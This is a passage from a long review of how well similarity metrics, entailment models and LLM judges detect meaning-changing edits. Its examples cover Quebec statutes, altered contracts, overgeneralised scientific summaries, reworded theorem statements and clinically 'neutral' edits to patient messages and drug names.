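Beauchemin and colleagues chose unrelated pairs of sentences with a ROUGE score of at most 0.25, so that the two sentences in each pair would share little wording. A program could therefore pass both checks perfectly by calculating ROUGE and setting every value up to 0.25 to zero. The same program would give 0.95 to a twenty-word sentence in which "must" had been changed to "may".

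### Reversing a rule with one small edit

Baral changes the legal effect of sentences while leaving almost all the wording alone. The test set has 373 edited sentences from two Quebec statutes, the Automobile Insurance Act and the Highway Safety Code. In 310 of them, the edit turns "doit" (must) into "peut" (may) or the reverse, swaps the insurer with the insured, deletes a negation, multiplies an amount by ten, changes "all" to "certain", or swaps "before" with "after". The other 63 edits, such as swapping "and" with "or", have a less certain legal effect. A grammar filter removes edits that read badly, since awkward French might affect the scores. The original and edited sentences have an average token Jaccard similarity of 0.93.

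No lawyer rated the edits, but Quebec law supports the label for the most common kind. Under section 51 of Quebec's *Interpretation Act* (1977), "shall" and "must" create an obligation, while "may" makes an act optional. Drafters don't always follow this distinction. In 2007, a speaker told a Canadian parliamentary committee that acts usually use "peut payer" (may pay) even when the payment is certain to be made (openparliament.ca).

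Baral measures how strongly a score reacts to an edit with the margin:

margin = (identical − edited) / (identical − unrelated),

where each term is the average score for that kind of pair. A margin of 0 means that the score treats the edited sentence like an exact copy, and 1 means that it treats it like an unrelated sentence. For BERTScore with the French model CamemBERTv2, the margin is

(1.000 − 0.982) / (1.000 − 0.193) = 0.018 / 0.807 = 0.022.

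For two-way entailment it is

(0.784 − 0.265) / (0.784 − 0.010) = 0.519 / 0.774 = 0.670.

Dividing by the score's own range allows a fair comparison with metrics whose values all lie close together. Adding a constant to a score or multiplying it by a constant leaves the margin unchanged, so the rescaled version of BERTScore would do no better.

All seven embedding and BERTScore variants had margins between 0.022 and 0.039, lower than the 0.079 for token Jaccard. They always scored the identical pair higher than the edited pair, but this is a weak result because almost any change to a sentence lowers these scores a little.

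Testing entailment in only one direction gave margins of 0.424 and 0.473. This is probably partly because a duty to do something usually implies permission to do it, and a rule about all drivers usually implies the same rule for certain drivers. An edit from "must" to "may" can therefore pass in one direction and fail only in the other.

The entailment model would have failed the usual check on identical pairs. Its average probability that a sentence implies itself was only 0.780, and it reached 0.99 for just 1.3 percent of sentences. Baral concludes that evaluators should report this check but not use it to exclude a metric. That is reasonable, but the low scores are still a practical problem. A check with the 0.85 threshold that Alkaeed and colleagues used for medical exam questions would reject an unchanged sentence with the average score, and faithful simplifications would probably score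 lower.

Some kinds of edit were much harder to detect than others:

| Edit | Number of sentences | Average margin of 13 scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Negation deleted | 21 | 0.333 |
| "Before" and "after" swapped | 9 | 0.272 |
| Amount multiplied by ten | 21 | 0.256 |
| "Must" to "may" | 82 | 0.241 |
| "May" to "must" | 111 | 0.167 |
| "All" to "certain" | 42 | 0.153 |
| "And" and "or" swapped | 53 | 0.069 |
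| Insurer and insured swapped | 14 | 0.035 |

These averages are low partly because most of the 13 scorers barely change their scores for any edit. But two-way entailment must also have done badly on the last row, where an average of 0.035 means the 13 margins add up to only 0.455. Unless some margins were negative, two-way entailment scored at most 0.455 on these sentences, well below its overall 0.670. This is a serious gap because swapping the insurer with the insured can change who has to pay, though 14 sentences are too few to measure it precisely.

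### A judge that takes one point off per error

Baral also tested an LLM judge, deepseek-chat, with a prompt based on the law students' rating scale. It gave identical sentences 10.00 out of 10 and unrelated sentences 1.06, so it did almost perfectly on the two usual checks. But it gave the sentences with reversed legal effect an average of 6.69. Its margin was (10.00 − 6.69) / (10.00 − 1.06), or 0.370.

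Much of this comes from the scoring rules, which take off one point for each error. A reversal counts as one error whether it changes a minor formality or removes the right to compensation. When Baral compared prompts using the same model, the margin was 0.421 with the students' rules and 0.687 with a bare instruction that left out the four error types. Repeating the test with an unchanged prompt moved the margin by only 0.002, so the difference isn't random variation. The bare instruction may also have lowered the judge's scores for faithful rewrites, but Baral did not test this.

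The judge also scored changes in one direction much higher. Sentences that changed "must" to "may" scored 4.72 on average, while those that changed "may" to "must" scored 8.02, within the band the students used for accurate rewrites. Baral's explanation is that the judge responds to how severe a change seems rather than to whether the two texts are equivalent. Losing a duty may well seem worse than gaining one, but changing "may" to "must" also misstates the rule. A driver would read that an optional procedure is compulsory, and an official whose power to suspend a licence became a duty would lose all discretion.

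The two groups contain different sentences, which could explain some of the gap. The drafting habit behind "peut payer" might also make some changes to "must" less drastic in practice. Neither seems likely to account for more than three points on a ten-point scale.

### Two camps of annotators

The law students disagreed sharply about the 297 insurance clauses. Three gave an average rating of 7.61 and the other two an average of 4.34. For 63 percent of the clauses, the highest and lowest ratings were at least six points apart. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that differences in expertise may have led some students to fill in context and case law that the isolated clauses lacked. They see the disagreement as a natural result of legal interpretation. But JUDGEBERT learned to predict the average, which may not match any student's rating. If three students give a clause 9 and two give it 2,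 the average is 6.2.

Baral measured how well one student could predict the others by correlating each student's ratings with the mean of the other four. The average correlation, which Baral calls the human ceiling, was 0.597. A metric can exceed this ceiling without being better than a law student, because predicting an average is easier than giving ratings that agree with it. Baral estimates that a metric could in principle reach about 0.90.

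The table compares the correlation with the students' average rating to the margin on the edited statutes.

| Scorer | Correlation with ratings (r) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.755 | 0.370 |
| Difference in length | 0.641 | 0.011 |
| BERTScore (FlauBERT) | 0.482 | 0.035 |
| LaBSE embedding | 0.409 | 0.039 |
| Two-way entailment | 0.395 | 0.670 |
| Token Jaccard | 0.303 | 0.079 |
| BERTScore (CamemBERTv2) | 0.291 | 0.022 |

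The change in length predicted the ratings better than any embedding, BERTScore or entailment metric, and slightly better than the typical student. Only the LLM judge did better. This is probably because omissions were the most common error and each one lowered the rating by a point. GPT-4's sentences averaged 14 words, compared with 19 in the originals, and the more a clause shrank, the more content it had probably lost. But length is almost useless for detecting a change from "must" to "may", because the number of words stays the same.

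The best argument for the older metrics is that real simplifications may mostly go wrong by leaving things out. If so, a score that follows the students' ratings may be more useful in everyday work than one that reacts to planted reversals. Baral doesn't report how often GPT-4 reversed a duty in the insurance clauses, and such errors may be rare. But a developer who chose a metric only for its correlation with the ratings couldn't be sure that it could catch one. Across the 13 scorers, the rank correlation between agreement with the ratings and sensitivity to planted reversals was 0.24, with a 95 percent interval from −0.39 to 0.75, so the data can't establish whether the two are related.

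Baral did not run JUDGEBERT itself on the edited statutes. JUDGEBERT's good correlation doesn't show how well it would do on them, since length alone gives most of that correlation. A fair test of the version with extra training pairs would also need other statutes, because Beauchemin and colleagues took those pairs from Quebec's car insurance and road safety legislation.

### The missing test on harmless rewrites

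Every edit in LEXFLIP is meant to change the law, so the margin rewards a metric for reacting to edits but never penalises it for overreacting. A program that returns 1 if two texts are identical and 0 otherwise passes both of the usual checks and has a perfect margin of (1 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 1, but it would reject every simplification.

Baral acknowledges that the test needs a matching set of harmless paraphrases and plans to add one in the next version. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) makes the same point about judges that check whether a legal answer cites a document that a later one has replaced. A judge that flagged every citation of an older document would have an excellent detection rate, so the test has to include older documents that are still valid.

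A paraphrase control matters most for entailment, which appears to perform best. Developers train entailment models largely on contrasts between negations, quantifiers, opposites, and words such as "must" and "may", and most of Baral's edits rely on the same contrasts. The model may be responding to a familiar kind of contrast and not to its legal effect. The edits also follow fixed templates, so a developer could tune a metric to detect them without improving it on other changes to legal meaning.

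Baral recommends using these metrics to decide which clauses a person should review first, but not using them to approve clauses for publication. The evidence supports this for the embedding scores, since a clause with a reversed duty would pass at almost any practical threshold. For entailment, the rate of false rejections is unknown, so even the amount of review work is hard to predict.

### Altered contracts

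Changes to a contract's legal meaning often involve more than one word. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of about 7,500 altered American contracts containing 23,955 edits. The originals are commercial contracts and non-disclosure agreements from two public collections. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, made five kinds of edit: adding ambiguity, omitting terms, using terms inconsistently, disrupting the structure and introducing direct contradictions. Within each kind, some edits conflict with another part of the contract and others conflict with a law.

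One original contract makes a company's use of a celebrity's name and image "subject to the prior written approval" of the celebrity. In the altered version on Roy Choudhury and colleagues' project page, the company "should aim to obtain" approval. The edit turns a requirement into a goal, which is similar to changing "must" to "may" but alters more of the wording.

A second Gemini model checked the edits, using the text of the relevant law where one applied, and discarded the weak ones. Three language technology researchers then reviewed a sample and confirmed 98.6 percent of the edits in it as meaningful contradictions. None of the three was a lawyer, although a legal expert had approved the categories. The sample size is unclear because the paper describes it as 25 percent of the dataset but gives a count of 13,275 edits, which is more than half.

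In the simplest task, models had access to the original and altered contracts and gave a yes-or-no answer on whether a document contained any discrepancy. The table shows the results for commercial contracts with ambiguous edits that conflict with a law. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Model | Altered contracts flagged | Unaltered contracts flagged |
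|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | about 82% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77% | about 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | about 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | about 88% |

Roy Choudhury and colleagues rank Gemini 2.5 Flash first because it had the highest F1 on these edits, 64 percent. But a program that always answered yes would have an F1 of about 66 percent. None of the four models could usefully separate altered contracts from unaltered ones, and three flagged unaltered contracts more often than altered ones.

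Some of those flags may have been correct, since a long commercial contract can contain a vague or inconsistent clause that nobody planted. The question also covered discrepancies in general, not whether two versions had the same legal effect. The result therefore mainly suggests that a yes-or-no question about a whole contract is too broad. It is weaker evidence that the models can't compare two clauses.

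In harder tasks, the models had to find each flaw, explain it and name the law it violated. LLM judges gave the explanations about 4 out of 5 for clarity but usually only 1.5 to 2.5 for completeness. The models named the right law less than 14 percent of the time. When given one worked example, they missed fewer flaws but raised more false alarms. All four models are now well behind the best available, so current models may do much better.

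Comparing documents one concept at a time may also help. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a method that splits a contract template into key concepts and has a language model test whether the contract implies each one. This shows a lawyer which terms are missing, and running the test in the other direction finds terms that the contract adds. The method is similar to checking a consultation note fact by fact.

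Small changes to numbers can still cause problems for contract software. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) presents a system that sorts proposed revisions and sends some to legal experts, but the system has trouble with budget increases and changes to milestone dates. An expert can correct such a change only if the system sends it for review.

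## Research findings and theorem statements in other words

A paraphrase of a research finding can keep the topic, the direction of the effect and every number, and still claim more than the study showed. Take an invented sentence:

> In this cohort of older patients, daily walking was associated with fewer falls over two years.

Walking may not have prevented any falls, since people who are steady on their feet probably walk more. Changing "was associated with" to "caused" rules out that explanation. The two versions have a token Jaccard score of 13/17, or 0.76, about the same as for a harmless change to "was linked to". Other edits widen the claim. Changing "was" to "is" suggests that the result holds generally, and deleting "In this cohort of older patients" extends it to everyone.

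### Overgeneralised summaries

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often language models broaden scientific claims when summarising them. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles. They called a conclusion "generalised" if it described a whole category without a quantifier ("parental warmth is protective"), reported a result in the present tense or recommended an action. Two researchers coded the texts. A third, who didn't know which texts came from a model, coded 100 of them, and agreement between coders (kappa) was between 0.79 and 0.95.

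Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries had one, first when the prompt only asked for a summary and then when it also said to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
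| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Telling the models to be accurate made every one except Claude 3.5 Sonnet worse, and nobody has established why. The newest of these models date from early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalised conclusion, meaning the number of summaries with one divided by the number without, were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95 percent interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is an overstatement. If 40 percent of the experts' summaries had a generalised conclusion, an odds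 ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 76 percent, less than twice as many. The comparison covered only GPT models and DeepSeek, not the Claude models, which did best on the abstracts.

The coding depends on grammar, and some of the changes it counts are mild. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer in adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" but kept the patient group and the comparison with nonsurgical care, and many doctors would accept that as the same finding. Another reported that a procedure for severely blocked leg arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option", although completing an operation doesn't show that it helps the patient. An equivalence check should reject the second summary but probably accept the first.

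Models can also weaken claims when they revise a text. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) studies this and separately checks whether the original claims were supported or overstated. Weakening an overstated claim makes the text more accurate, but the revision still isn't equivalent to the original.

### How people and models read the tense

Whether a change of tense matters depends partly on the reader. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate how widely 18 research conclusions applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Each person saw six conclusions in the general present tense ("statins reduce"), six in the past tense and six with a hedge such as "might". The past tense lowered ratings by an average of 0.36 points, and hedges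 by 0.30.

Psychologists' ratings dropped 0.49 points more for the past tense than laypeople's did. The drops for ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered the same questions 50 times each, were 0.20 and 0.28 points smaller than laypeople's, so the two models probably rated the tenses about the same. An LLM judge with this tendency might miss a change of tense that an expert would notice, though rating one sentence is a different task from comparing two.

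The groups also disagreed about the best way to report a result. Among the human participants, 64 percent chose "this study suggests" and only 6 percent chose the bare present tense. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare present tense 52 percent of the time.

### Whether similarity scores register the change

No one appears to have published a test of how embedding similarity or factuality scores respond when "was associated with" becomes "causes", so it would be too early to say that these checks fail on such edits.

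The closest evidence concerns certainty. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), researchers had language models make scientific sentences sound more or less certain, often by adding a word such as "definitely". They then calculated the cosine similarity between the original and altered sentences to confirm that the content was otherwise unchanged. The median was close to 1, and they discarded the pairs with lower scores. This result is discouraging for anyone who needs to detect changes in certainty, because any threshold below the median would accept at least half of the pairs. But it doesn't give a false acceptance rate for a particular threshold, and it covers only one small embedding model.

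*MindCopilot* (2026), which evaluates AI writing assistants, says similarity metrics can't detect the removal of "some studies suggest". The example is plausible, but it can't show how often the problem occurs.

Two-way entailment, which requires the original and the paraphrase to imply each other, should in principle do better at catching a change from "was associated with" to "caused". "Caused" normally implies "was associated with", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the edit fails the check.

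Some checks test only whether two texts report the same finding, and ignore its strength by design. In *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022) paired sentences from papers with sentences from news stories and tweets. They accepted a news pair as matching, without asking annotators, if its cosine was above 0.9 and its Jaccard score above 0.5. In a pilot with 400 pairs, all those above 0.9 looked essentially equivalent. People rated the less certain pairs from 1 to 5 for how closely the findings matched. The "caused" version of the walking sentence easily passes the Jaccard threshold.

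Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, took 800 of these pairs with a score above 4, excluding near-identical ones, and had new annotators label the strength of each claim. Only 45.5 percent of the pairs were labelled as expressing the same causal relation in both versions. The true share is probably higher, because annotators labelled each sentence separately and agreed poorly (kappa 0.21), so two sentences with the same meaning could easily get different labels. Annotators compared the generality of the two versions directly, and judged the reported version broader in 42.5 percent of the news pairs and 67.4 percent of the tweet pairs.

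Developers can also explicitly instruct a judge to look for stronger claims. The prompt in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) has the judge first decide whether a quoted source makes the same point as a clinical claim. If it does, but the claim goes further, the judge must choose one of three labels: inflated strength, widened scope, or association turned into causation. *meta-pipe* (2026), a system that drafts systematic reviews, searches its own text for 12 patterns, including causal verbs used for data from non-randomised studies. Checking for those verbs requires knowing the study design, which a comparison of two sentences lacks. "Resulted in" is often justified for a randomised trial but rarely for a cohort study. A developer would still need to test both the prompt and the pattern list on altered claims, because neither shows how often a model applies it correctly.

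### Reworded theorem statements

In mathematics, a small change in wording can make a true statement false. Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, tested language models that translate mathematical statements from ordinary language into Isabelle or Lean, formal languages in which a program can check proofs. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet first produced rewordings by translating existing formal statements into ordinary language. Both models then translated these rewordings back into formal language.

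The Isabelle rewordings had cosine similarities of about 0.64 to 0.72 with the original ordinary-language statements. Moore and Shah took this as a sign that the meaning had largely survived, and so attributed later differences mainly to the models' sensitivity to wording. The similarity scores can't support that step. Consider the statement "For every positive real number x, x + 1/x is at least 2." It is true. Now change "positive" to "non-negative":

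- original: x + 1/x ≥ 2 for all x > 0
- altered: x + 1/x ≥ 2 for all x ≥ 0

The altered version includes x = 0. Lean and Isabelle both define 1/0 as 0, so the left side is 0 and the statement is false. A one-word edit like this would probably score well above 0.72, since Frias's change from "withhold" to "administer" scored 0.96.

A good translator given the altered statement should write "≥" where the reference has ">". Moore and Shah scored translations by BLEU against the reference and by whether they compiled. The correct translation would lose BLEU points for the changed symbol, and the loss would count as evidence of the model's sensitivity. The translation would still compile, because compiling shows only that a statement is well formed, not that it is true.

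Another possible explanation for the results is that Claude benefited from extra information in the rewordings rather than from different phrasing. On the Lean statements, Claude's share of first attempts that compiled rose from 37.5 percent with the original wording to 47.2 percent with its own rewording, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 9.7 to 7.0 percent with the same rewording. The rewordings came from the formal statements, so they may have spelled out variable types and conditions that the original wording left implicit.

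Moore and Shah told the models to preserve the exact logical meaning, and most of the rewordings may well be faithful. As with the reworded exam questions, an expert check of a sample, or a set of deliberately altered statements, would have supported their conclusion better.

### Proving that two formal statements are equivalent

Formal statements allow a much stricter check. If a program finds proofs that statement A implies statement B and that B implies A, a proof checker can confirm both without using a threshold. In the example above, a program can also prove that the statements differ, because the original is provable and x = 0 is a counterexample to the altered one. Failing to find a proof of equivalence does not show that two statements differ, since a proof may exist but be hard to find.

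However, any two theorems imply each other in this sense, because a provable statement follows from any assumption. A program could show that the inequality for positive x is "equivalent" to the theorem that there are infinitely many primes by proving both. Stronger theorem provers make this easier. An evaluator can reduce the problem by allowing only modest steps between the statements, such as renaming variables, rearranging terms or replacing a word with its definition, but will then sometimes reject a faithful rewording that needs a longer argument.

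A proof that two formal statements are equivalent does not show that either was translated correctly from ordinary language. If a model writes "x > 0" for both "positive" and "non-negative", the two formal statements will be identical and the proof will be correct, but the English sentences will still mean different things. Someone has to compare each formal statement with its English source. Most medical findings have no agreed formal version.

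### A judge that rejected equivalent wording

Strict rules about the scope of a claim can also cause false rejections. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written answers to medical questions with the conclusions of Cochrane reviews, which systematically combine the evidence on a question. They split each answer into single facts and had GPT-5.4-mini judge whether the review supported each one.

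One fact stated that antibiotics don't meaningfully shorten longer-term symptoms in children with acute upper respiratory infections or acute rhinosinusitis (inflammation of the nose and sinuses). The review found that antibiotics for the common cold did no better than placebo at curing people or ending persistent symptoms, and found no evidence of benefit for "persisting acute purulent rhinitis in children or adults". Two physicians marked the fact as supported, but the judge rejected it because the review didn't mention rhinosinusitis and "longer-term symptom duration" differed from persistence of symptoms.

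The judge's answer is understandable, because the physicians' written guidelines require a supported fact to match the source in scope, certainty, specificity, comparison group and time frame, "with no additional inference or assumptions required". These conditions help detect exaggerated findings, and the guidelines count an overgeneralised fact as contradicted. But applied literally, the conditions also exclude the medical knowledge that lets a physician treat two descriptions as the same condition. Even the physicians disagreed about some facts, such as whether evidence for more intensive stroke rehabilitation supports a claim that additional sessions "may" help.

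Jung and colleagues list missed clinical synonyms as one of the judge's two common errors. Overall, the judge still agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. For checking whether the review supported the AI's facts, the average kappa was 0.51 between the judge and the physicians and 0.52 among the physicians. Missed synonyms could still distort a comparison between AI systems if one paraphrases medical terms more freely than another.

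They may also lower every system's score. GPT-6.1 Sol had a factual F1 of 0.41 when the researchers blocked access to the reviews. Submitting the reviews' own conclusions as answers scored 0.95, so the judge usually recognises a correct answer in the original words. This doesn't show how the judge would score an equally correct answer in other words, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Written rules for accepting a rewording

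A research team can instead decide in advance which differences to ignore. Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, where four language models extracted 22 details, such as the type of AI and the main performance measure, from each of 91 papers on AI in brain imaging. In an earlier test that required exact matches, all four models scored zero on the main performance measure, although they had identified it correctly in about 90 percent of papers.

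The team finished its rules before judging any answers. Reviewers accepted an answer that had the same meaning as the expert reference and differed only in

- an abbreviation or its full form,
- capitalisation,
- a synonym, or
- minor wording that left the category unchanged.

Three reviewers judged the answers independently and settled disagreements by consensus. They rejected an answer if the wording changed the category, the interpretation of a study's methods or the "level of evidentiary support".

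These rules raised the models' accuracy from 46.5–56.4 percent to 80.5–83.4 percent. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from about ten percentage points to three, so most of the apparent difference had come from wording. The rules also helped separate real errors from differences in format. All four models gave the same answer for 910 details, and 129 of these answers did not exactly match the reference. After the review, 43 still counted as wrong, so answers that all the models agree on still need to be checked against the reference.

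Sanlier and colleagues wrote their rules for short table entries, but the rules transfer fairly well to research findings. "Was linked to" would pass as a synonym for "was associated with", while "caused" would fail because it implies stronger evidence. In the antibiotics case, reviewers would still have to decide whether rhinosinusitis is another name for the condition in the review or a different category. They could record that decision and apply it to every later answer, which is harder to ensure with a judge that decides each case afresh.

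## Edits whose clinical neutrality is disputed

Some designers of robustness tests declare a whole kind of edit clinically neutral, such as adding typos or replacing a generic drug name with a brand name, and count every changed answer as a model error. This avoids the one-by-one screening of rewrites used in the exam-question study, but the result is only as reliable as the assumption that these edits are neutral.

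### Patient messages in a different style

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited messages from patients to see whether language models would change their advice. The messages were 61 invented cancer cases, each with a question from the patient, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where doctors answer health questions. The researchers used simple rules to add typos or extra spaces, turn full stops into exclamation marks, or put the text in capitals or lower case. They used the language model Llama 3 8B to swap or remove the patient's gender, make the message sound unsure ("possibly", "I think"), or make it "colorful" ("wow", "really").

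Four models replied to each message, and Llama 3 8B extracted three yes-or-no answers from each reply: whether the patient should self-manage at home, see a clinician in person, or get a test, referral or other resource. A model's advice can vary even when the message stays the same, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which answers changed when they repeated the original message. The table shows the remaining change in percentage points, averaged over the models.

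| Edit | Self-care advice changed | Newly advised to self-manage | Visit advice changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Unsure language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

Where the researchers had clinicians' answers for comparison, wrong advice to self-manage rose by about 4 points. Overall accuracy did not change, so the edits must also have corrected some errors. A second experiment with random sampling turned off is hard to interpret because the researchers assume in the text that unedited messages produce no changes, but their results table lists 24 percent for them and 25.5 percent for colourful language.

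To keep the edits neutral, Gourabathina and colleagues excluded conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer and left the lists of diagnoses and medicines unchanged. They reviewed the model-written edits by hand, but report no review by clinicians, and compared the average length and sentiment score of the original and edited messages. The sentiment score is a poor check on clinical meaning. For the cancer cases, it was −0.74 originally, −0.63 with colourful language and −0.94 in lower case, so removing the capitals changed it almost twice as much as adding colourful language.

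### Style or clinical information

The advice could have changed because the models respond to style, or because the edits gave them different clinical information. Lower case is the best evidence for an effect of style, because it carries no information about a patient's illness but still changed self-care advice by 6 points, mostly towards staying at home. Typos are less clearly neutral, because altering 3 percent of the characters in a typical forum post introduces about 27 errors, and one could fall in a drug name.

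Colourful and unsure language changed the advice more often, and some of the extra changes may be reasonable. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) includes an example made with the same model and similar prompts. A woman having chemotherapy for bowel cancer writes that she feels "really lightheaded" and almost passed out, but her husband caught her. In the unsure version, she is "sort of lightheaded" and "might have almost passed out". She also suggests low blood pressure as a cause and asks about drinking water. In the colourful version, she asks whether she should go to the emergency room.

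A doctor could reasonably find the unsure version less alarming. But in every version her husband had to catch her, and her record lists recent diarrhoea, insulin and a blood-pressure drug. A model that recommended rest at home because she sounded unsure would therefore probably be wrong.

The unsure rewrites of forum posts in this dataset averaged 264 words, compared with 164 for the originals, so the model could easily have added content. In *The Medium is the Message*, the same kind of edit raised the average length only from 175 to 182 words, so those rewrites were probably more faithful.

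The direction of the changes also helps to separate the two explanations. For colourful language, 6.5 of the 12.9 points were new advice to self-manage, which leaves about 6.4 towards more care if both rates cover all the cases, as their definitions suggest. That even split looks more like instability, because a sensible response to a more frightened patient should mostly be more care. For unsure language, about 6.8 of the 9.8 points were towards more care, which would make sense if the models were recommending an examination because the patient's account was vague.

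Sex can still matter in the cases that remain after gendered cancers are excluded. In one forum post, a 21-year-old woman describes a first seizure followed by a migraine, and the edit changes her to a man. The advice to see a doctor should stay the same, but the list of tests should change because a doctor would normally order a pregnancy test for the woman before choosing scans and drugs. The answer to the study's question about resources is "yes" for both patients, so it doesn't reflect this difference. The edit is therefore reasonably neutral for the study's three broad questions but not for a detailed treatment plan.

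### Whether clinicians change their decisions too

A more direct way to test neutrality is to give clinicians the edited texts. For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, 36 medical students answered the same three questions as the models. The paper reports that gender and style edits affected the students less. It measures stability by mutual information, or how much the answer to the original text reveals about the answer to the edited one:

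MI = Σ P(a, b) · log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

where a is the answer to the original, b is the answer to the edited text, and the sum runs over all combinations of yes and no.

Mutual information is low for anyone who gives nearly every patient the same answer. A model that recommends self-care for 2 percent of patients and never changes its answer after the edit scores 0.10 (using natural logarithms). A student who recommends self-care for half of the patients and changes one answer in ten after the edit scores 0.37, despite being less stable. The models in the study almost never recommended self-care and almost always recommended a test or referral, so the comparison favours the students.

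The students changed their decisions when they read AI-written summaries of simulated consultations instead of the original case descriptions. Their self-care recommendations rose by more than 30 percent, while the models' average recommendations barely changed. The paper's subtitle calls all its edits "non-content", but one of the printed summaries drops the patient's age and sex and adds that the patient has no known allergies. The students may have been right to respond to such changes, in which case the models' stability would be a weakness.

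In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison using ten qualified physicians. Three physicians judged each version of a case, and none saw two versions of the same case. The researchers kept only the cases in which the majority decision stayed the same after the edit. On these cases, the models' agreement with the physicians' original decisions still fell, with drops ranging from 1.3 points for MedGemma 27B to 14.2 points for DeepSeek-R1 32B. GPT-4o's agreement fell by 3.6 points.

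The physicians' own accuracy rose by 0.8 points on these cases, but that is not a fair benchmark, because the selection removed the cases in which their majority judgement had changed. The models' losses are still good evidence that style affects broad decisions, but the direction of the effect varies. The edits in this study tended to increase unnecessary care, while *The Medium is the Message* emphasised reduced care. The five models tested are also well behind the best current ones.

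*Sense and Sensitivity* acknowledges in its limitations section that an unchanged yes-or-no decision doesn't prove that two texts are clinically equivalent. A physician could recommend a visit for both versions but want one patient seen today and the other next week. The majority decision of three physicians can also stay the same when one of them changes their answer. Doctors often disagree about significance, as the radiologists did.

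### Brand and generic drug names

A drug's generic and brand names can refer to the same medicine, so replacing the generic name with a brand name looks like a safer edit. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced RABBITS, a test based on 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA, a similar exam dataset. Replacing generic names with brand names lowered models' accuracy by about 4 points on average.

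| Model | Original names | Brand names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 87.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.6% | 69.7% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 65.4% | 56.9% |

Some of the other results are odd. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 97 percent, well above the stronger GPT-4o, and Gemini 1 Pro improved by 4 points after the swap. Most models got worse, however. The larger ones could match brand and generic names over 97 percent of the time when asked directly, but did not reliably apply those matches on the test.

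Gallifant and colleagues suspect the models had memorised exam questions. Dolma, a public collection of training text, contained material overlapping with 99 percent of the MedQA test questions but only 34 percent of those in MedMCQA, and accuracy fell less on MedQA. A small drop may therefore mean that a model remembers the question despite the new name. Accuracy probably also fell because brand names are rarer in training text. In Dolma, the median generic name appeared 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times.

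RABBITS does not appear to have been repeated on the leading models of 2026. The closest newer evidence concerns generic drug names, whose endings often show the class of drug. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on invented names such as "dimicillin". The models often treated these as real drugs of the class the ending suggested.

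The small model Olmo 3 showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51 to 59 percent of 653 real drugs, according to Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026). For another 12 to 18 percent, it seemed to rely on the ending of the drug's name. Brand names usually lack these endings, so replacing a generic name with a brand name could remove the clue such a model depends on. This would be a real weakness in the model, because both names refer to the same medicine.

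Current models use both generic and brand names for drugs. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice, among answers that named the antidepressant sertraline, 35 percent of those to patients and 17 percent of those to clinicians included the brand name Zoloft. These figures do not show whether the models give equally good advice whichever name is used.

### When a drug-name swap is safe

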